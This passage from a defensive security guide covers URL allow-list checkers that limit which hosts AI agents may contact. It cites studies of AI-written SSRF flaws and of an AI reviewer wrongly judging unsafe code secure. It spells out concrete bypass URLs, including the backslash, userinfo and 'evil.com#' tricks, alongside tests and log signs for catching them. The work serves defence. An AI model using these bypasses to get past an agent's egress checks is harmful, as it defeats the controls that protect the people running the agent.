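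GitHub rates the substring query's precision as high, but Peng and colleagues found that it missed two insecure checks, which differed only slightly from ones it catches, and flagged a secure one. All of GitHub's Python examples write the host name directly in the code. If a checker loads its host names from a settings file, the reviewer should run the query on a copy with a known fault before treating a lack of warnings as evidence that the checker is secure. The code with the browser-use flaw would also have looked correct, because it called a URL parser and included the leading dot in its suffix test.

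GitHub's example of a safe check can be bypassed. It parses the URL with `urlparse`, tests whether `hostname` ends in `.example.com`, and redirects the browser to the original URL string. The earlier backslash trick, `https://attacker.example\.example.com/`, therefore passes the test and sends the browser to `attacker.example`.

Static analysis can miss many weaknesses that people find by reading the code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test on code from GitHub Copilot, in which CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18.46% of the samples and human readers found it in 73.84%. Those figures cover many kinds of weakness, not only faulty URL checks.

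An AI reviewer can also accept unsafe code. *SastBench* (2026) describes a redirect flaw in code that failed to block addresses starting with `//`. With a simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 assumed that a variable called `pathname` could hold only a path and judged the code safe. With a better prompt, it examined the patterns and found the flaw. A review prompt should therefore ask for a URL that gets past the checker, which the harness can then try.

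### Checkers written by AI

Coding agents rarely restrict destinations unless someone asks them to. Wu and colleagues gave six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, tasks whose specifications never mentioned security. Seven of the vulnerabilities tested were SSRF flaws, each set as three tasks of different sizes. The agents' code worked in 89.7% of the 126 attempts at these tasks, but it was also secure in only three (2.4%).

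The researchers reran four of the models with an added sentence that asked for secure code but didn't specify which destinations to refuse. For three of them, the share of all tasks with working, secure code rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points, but SSRF stayed near the bottom.

A smaller test had a similar result. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Tenzai gave five coding agents an application in which they could introduce an SSRF flaw, and all five did. AppSec Day Israel (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, in which each agent built three applications and the researchers found 70 vulnerabilities in total.

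These results concern a restriction that nobody requested. There are only a few individual cases showing whether an agent writes a checker correctly when asked for one. In *XOXO* (2025), a study of attacks on coding assistants, GPT-4.1 wrote a correct domain check in one context, but left out the dot in the suffix test after the researchers renamed a variable in the surrounding code. *SecPI* (2026) describes a task in which the model QwQ 32B had to build an address from a subdomain and a domain. Without a check on the subdomain, the value `evil.com#` produces `https://evil.com#.example.com`, whose host is `evil.com`. Both models are old, and a current one may do better.

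Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models on 119 tasks and found that newer ones write safer code overall. But no family of models closed the gap between code that works and code that is also secure, and some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors on particular weaknesses. They advise rerunning security checks after every change of model.

A developer who asks an agent for a checker should specify in the request which origins are allowed, how to treat userinfo and redirects, and what happens on an error. The developer should also hide some of the test cases from the agent. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote code that let a user read any file on the server through a `file:` URL. The agent had tested the code only with files inside the permitted folder. The code passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 security tests.

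### When to accept a checker

A pass rate of 98% isn't good enough, because an attacker can use the other 2% every time. The reviewer should accept a checker only if:

1. Every valid case reaches the listed origin and no other.
2. Every refused case causes no lookup and no connection.
3. Someone has explained every difference between the two parsers.
4. An empty list, a missing list and an error inside the checker all lead to refusal.
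5. Every route to the network, including a second HTTP client, passes the same tests.
6. The tests run automatically when the code, the HTTP library or the language version changes.

Criterion 4 would have caught browser-use's habit of approving everything when its list was empty. Criterion 5 would have caught vLLM's second client.

### Signs of failure in the logs

A deployed checker should log the requested text, the origin it found and its verdict. Another program, usually the egress proxy, should log the hosts the agent actually contacts. Comparing the two logs gives the most useful evidence of whether the checker works.

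| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The proxy records a host that the checker never approved | Some code bypasses the checker, or the client reads the URL differently |
| The checker approved text containing a backslash, an @ sign before the path or a control character | A parser is repairing malformed URLs, and the client may repair them differently |
| Refusals stop after a new release | The checker isn't running, or its list failed to load |
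| An error in the checker, followed by a request | The program treats errors as approval |
| One task tries several spellings of the same host | Someone is looking for a bypass |

The first sign justifies switching off the agent's web access until someone finds the cause. The last sign may mean the checker is working, but the team should read that task's approved requests as well as the refused ones.

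### Turning an advisory into a test

A published flaw in someone else's software is a free test case. With the browser-use flaw that Mudryi and colleagues reported, the steps are:

1. Copy the URL from the advisory exactly: `https://example.com:pass@localhost:8080`.
2. Work out each host's role. The checker approved `example.com`, and the browser contacted `localhost`.
3. Substitute the test names and leave every other character alone.
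4. Run the test against the faulty code and confirm that it fails.
5. Run it against the checker under review, and keep it permanently under the advisory's number.

```python
def test_cve_2025_47241():
    url = "https://docs.example.com:pass@attacker.example:8080/"
    assert contacted(url) == set()
```

The third step matters because a tidied-up URL may not trigger the bug. For example, browser-use's faulty code refused the URL without `:pass`. The fourth step catches such mistakes. Wu and colleagues required it for their security tests, which had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the fixed code. If the old version is hard to install, copying the faulty function from the advisory into the test project is usually enough.
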